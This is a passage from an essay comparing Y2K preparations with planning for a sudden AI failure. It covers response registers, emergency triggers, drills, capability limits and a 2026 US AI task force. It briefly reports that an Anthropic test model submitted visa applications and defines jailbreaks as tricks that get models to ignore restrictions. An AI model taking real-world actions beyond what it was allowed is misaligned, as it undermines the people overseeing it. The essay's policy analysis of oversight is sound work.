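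The post then gives reasons why Y2K went better than the pandemic, and most of them count against its title. Unlike a virus, the date fault did not return in a new form after a bank had sent its consultants home. The work had a definite end. Anyone could set a clock forward and see what would happen if they did nothing, which one reader thought must have been the decisive factor. Another reader pointed out that companies had about three years for a job they needed to do once, while governments had about three weeks in March 2020 to choose measures that people then had to keep up indefinitely. A sudden AI failure is more like March 2020. The comparison with Y2K is more reasonable for slower work, such as agreeing on tests before a model is released.

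Mengesha, by contrast, assumes that prevention will sometimes fail. AI companies' safety policies cover what a company will do when its own model reaches a given level of danger, but they cover little of what the power company, the cloud provider and the government would do next. In a crisis, these organizations would be discussing their response with each other for the first time. Mengesha attributes this gap to incentives. A company that slows down or pays for spare capacity bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit, so each company waits for the others to act.

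Experiments that Mengesha cites help explain why a known date mattered so much for Y2K. In these games, players pay into a common fund to avert a climate catastrophe, which happens if they collect too little. When players are uncertain how much is needed, contributions collapse, even among those who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate, because each expects the others to give less. Y2K's threshold was a date that everyone knew. The organisers of an AI response would have to get cooperation without a known threshold, though laboratory games played for small sums may be a poor guide to how badly that would go.

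Chatham House's paper is pessimistic about cooperation before a crisis and argues for preparing to use one when it comes. Its examples of reforms prompted by a crisis are the nuclear safety rules after Chernobyl, the banking rules after the 2008 crash and the stronger cyber authorities after the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks. In the cases it covers, the response worked best where institutions, experts and monitoring already existed. It therefore recommends that governments give their AI security institutes a formal role in emergencies, define in advance what would trigger emergency decisions, and draft treaties that countries could sign quickly after a crisis.

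Y2K is an awkward case for this argument because more than 170 countries cooperated before anything serious had gone wrong. But the fault they were working to fix gave no country an advantage. If the United States and China each see advanced AI as a prize, as the paper says, the Y2K effort is weak evidence that foresight alone would be enough to bring about cooperation this time.

Some people doubt that the kind of emergency others are planning for will happen. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) responds to an Axios report that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. The companies reportedly expected it within six to twelve months, or between April and October 2027. Lawson writes that for thirty years, exercises and films about cyberattacks have presented disaster as inevitable, on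 the assumption that only fear would get Washington to act. In one exercise, published in 1996 by the research organisation RAND, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks. He says that in the actual war with Iran, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. He thinks the AI companies' intended audience is Congress, and that such stories benefit the people who tell them.

Anyone who thinks Y2K was a scare can reasonably suspect that a sudden AI failure is another. Quiggin's account of managers' incentives in Y2K would support that suspicion, because officials who prepare for an AI failure have the same reasons to be too cautious.

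The record Lawson describes is a good reason to distrust forecasts of imminent catastrophe but a weaker reason to do without a plan, and he agrees that contingency plans are important. Whether a plan is worthwhile depends largely on its cost. Suppose a standing centre cost $50 million a year, about the upper estimate for the ICC, and its faster response to a serious failure would save $5 billion. The centre would be worth having if the chance of such a failure were above 1% a year. Requiring every hospital and utility in the country to keep enough staff to work by hand would cost far more, and sceptics could fairly ask for better evidence than a scenario to justify it.

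### Plans, triggers and drills

Mengesha proposes a public register of plans. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for responding to them. Every plan would follow the same format, stating what the organization will do if a given event happens and what resources it will use. In this scenario, the bank might file a plan to move its payments to a second AI provider within two hours. The hospital and the utility might name the same provider. Whoever ran the register would see that all three were counting on the same spare capacity, which none of them could have discovered alone.

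Firms could file plans they don't intend to follow. Mengesha would make them post bonds that they lose if they fail to act, and would reward good plans with lighter regulation or better access to government contracts. Mengesha also expects companies to resist, since a written trigger limits their freedom to decide later. The Council had a similar problem with surveys and partly solved it by keeping individual answers confidential. The register could keep plans confidential too, because only the people coordinating the response need to read the hospital's plan.

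Agreed triggers would save time on the day, but they are difficult to set. Imagine a rule that the developer must suspend a model's permission to act, while letting it go on answering questions, whenever two sectors report serious errors on the same day. With three sectors and a 1 in 50 chance of an ordinary error in each, two or more would report by coincidence about once in two years. Official American policy counts 16 critical infrastructure sectors. With 16, the chance on any given day is

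1 − 0.98¹⁶ − 16 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁵ = 4%

so the rule would suspend the model about every 25 days for no reason. People would soon ignore it or get it repealed. A usable trigger would have to require that the reports concern the same model and a similar kind of action, and somebody would have to check this quickly.

Drills are the cheapest of these remedies and need no new law. A utility can disconnect the model on a quiet afternoon and find out how long its staff can manage without it. This shows whether the utility could keep operating if a failure forced it to shut the model off, though it doesn't reveal the fault itself, as a test with the clock set forward can. Lawson's criticism applies mostly to exercises that companies design and then describe to politicians. If a drill shows that a hospital's pharmacists need three hours to find the paper forms, that is useful to know whatever anyone's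 motives were.

### A limit in place of a date

A limit on how capable a model may be could partly substitute for a deadline. Mengesha describes such limits in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each policy set capability levels that required stricter safeguards, and the company committed to holding back a model that lacked them. The companies could also agree on common levels, which would require a common measure of capability.

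One possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, and one that gave each of them 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity therefore means better prediction.

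But predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can make it much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting the next word. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more powerful.

A better measure might avoid this problem. With a limit, as with the date change, everyone would know in advance when the safeguards had to be ready, and people could see a company approaching it unprepared. But companies that set a limit can also move it, which nobody could do with 1 January 2000. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allowed for weaker safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without them.

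A limit on ability would also do little about the failure on Tuesday. The model in the scenario need not be especially capable, and it could be within every agreed limit on the day of its release. It does so much damage because a bank, a hospital and a utility all rely on it. A limit on how many essential services may depend on one model would address the problem more directly, though regulators would first need the inventory that few organisations have.

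### The US task force

President Trump announced a federal AI task force on 4 October 2026, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and Trump said it would contact groups including AI companies and critical infrastructure providers, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

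Its charter gives it 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It is to review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal. That phrase seems to rule out a new power to halt AI. The day after the announcement, The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the task force would have. Clayton also wanted to prevent overregulation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

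The task force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October and set up three committees, on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) reports that the reporting and response committee, led by Emil Michael of the Pentagon, will develop ways for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. Leaders of the task force had warned companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

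A separate working group deals with a voluntary accord that six AI companies signed in September. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump has called it "morally binding".

Michael's reporting system would only partly fill one of the gaps in the scenario. AI companies would report to the government, but the first people to see the harm work at a bank, a hospital and a utility, and the developer might hear of it last. The infrastructure committee could fill the rest of the gap by giving owners a place to report a model's behaviour and telling them whom to call at the company that made it.

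Like the Council, the task force is small and relies on other agencies. But Koskinen had 22 months and no other job, while Clayton has four months and also runs the country's intelligence agencies. Much of what he has promised so far is study, which is a sensible start for a body that has to find out what the government can already do. Somebody else, however, would have to staff a centre at night.

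In their letter to Clayton of 17 November, Cantwell and Rounds also asked for the task force to bring together AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators and federal agencies, and to start a national competition to shorten the time between finding a serious flaw and protecting systems from it. They wrote that installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months. They also want NIST to set standards for AI agents that defend software, including limits on what the agents may access and continuous monitoring of what they do. Such limits would reduce the damage on Tuesday if they also covered the agents that approve payments and schedule work on power lines. The senators asked for a plan that names the responsible agencies, sets milestones and states the money and legal powers needed.

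Clayton had not commented on the letter by the next day (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). If the 120 days run from the first meeting, they end on 12 February 2027.
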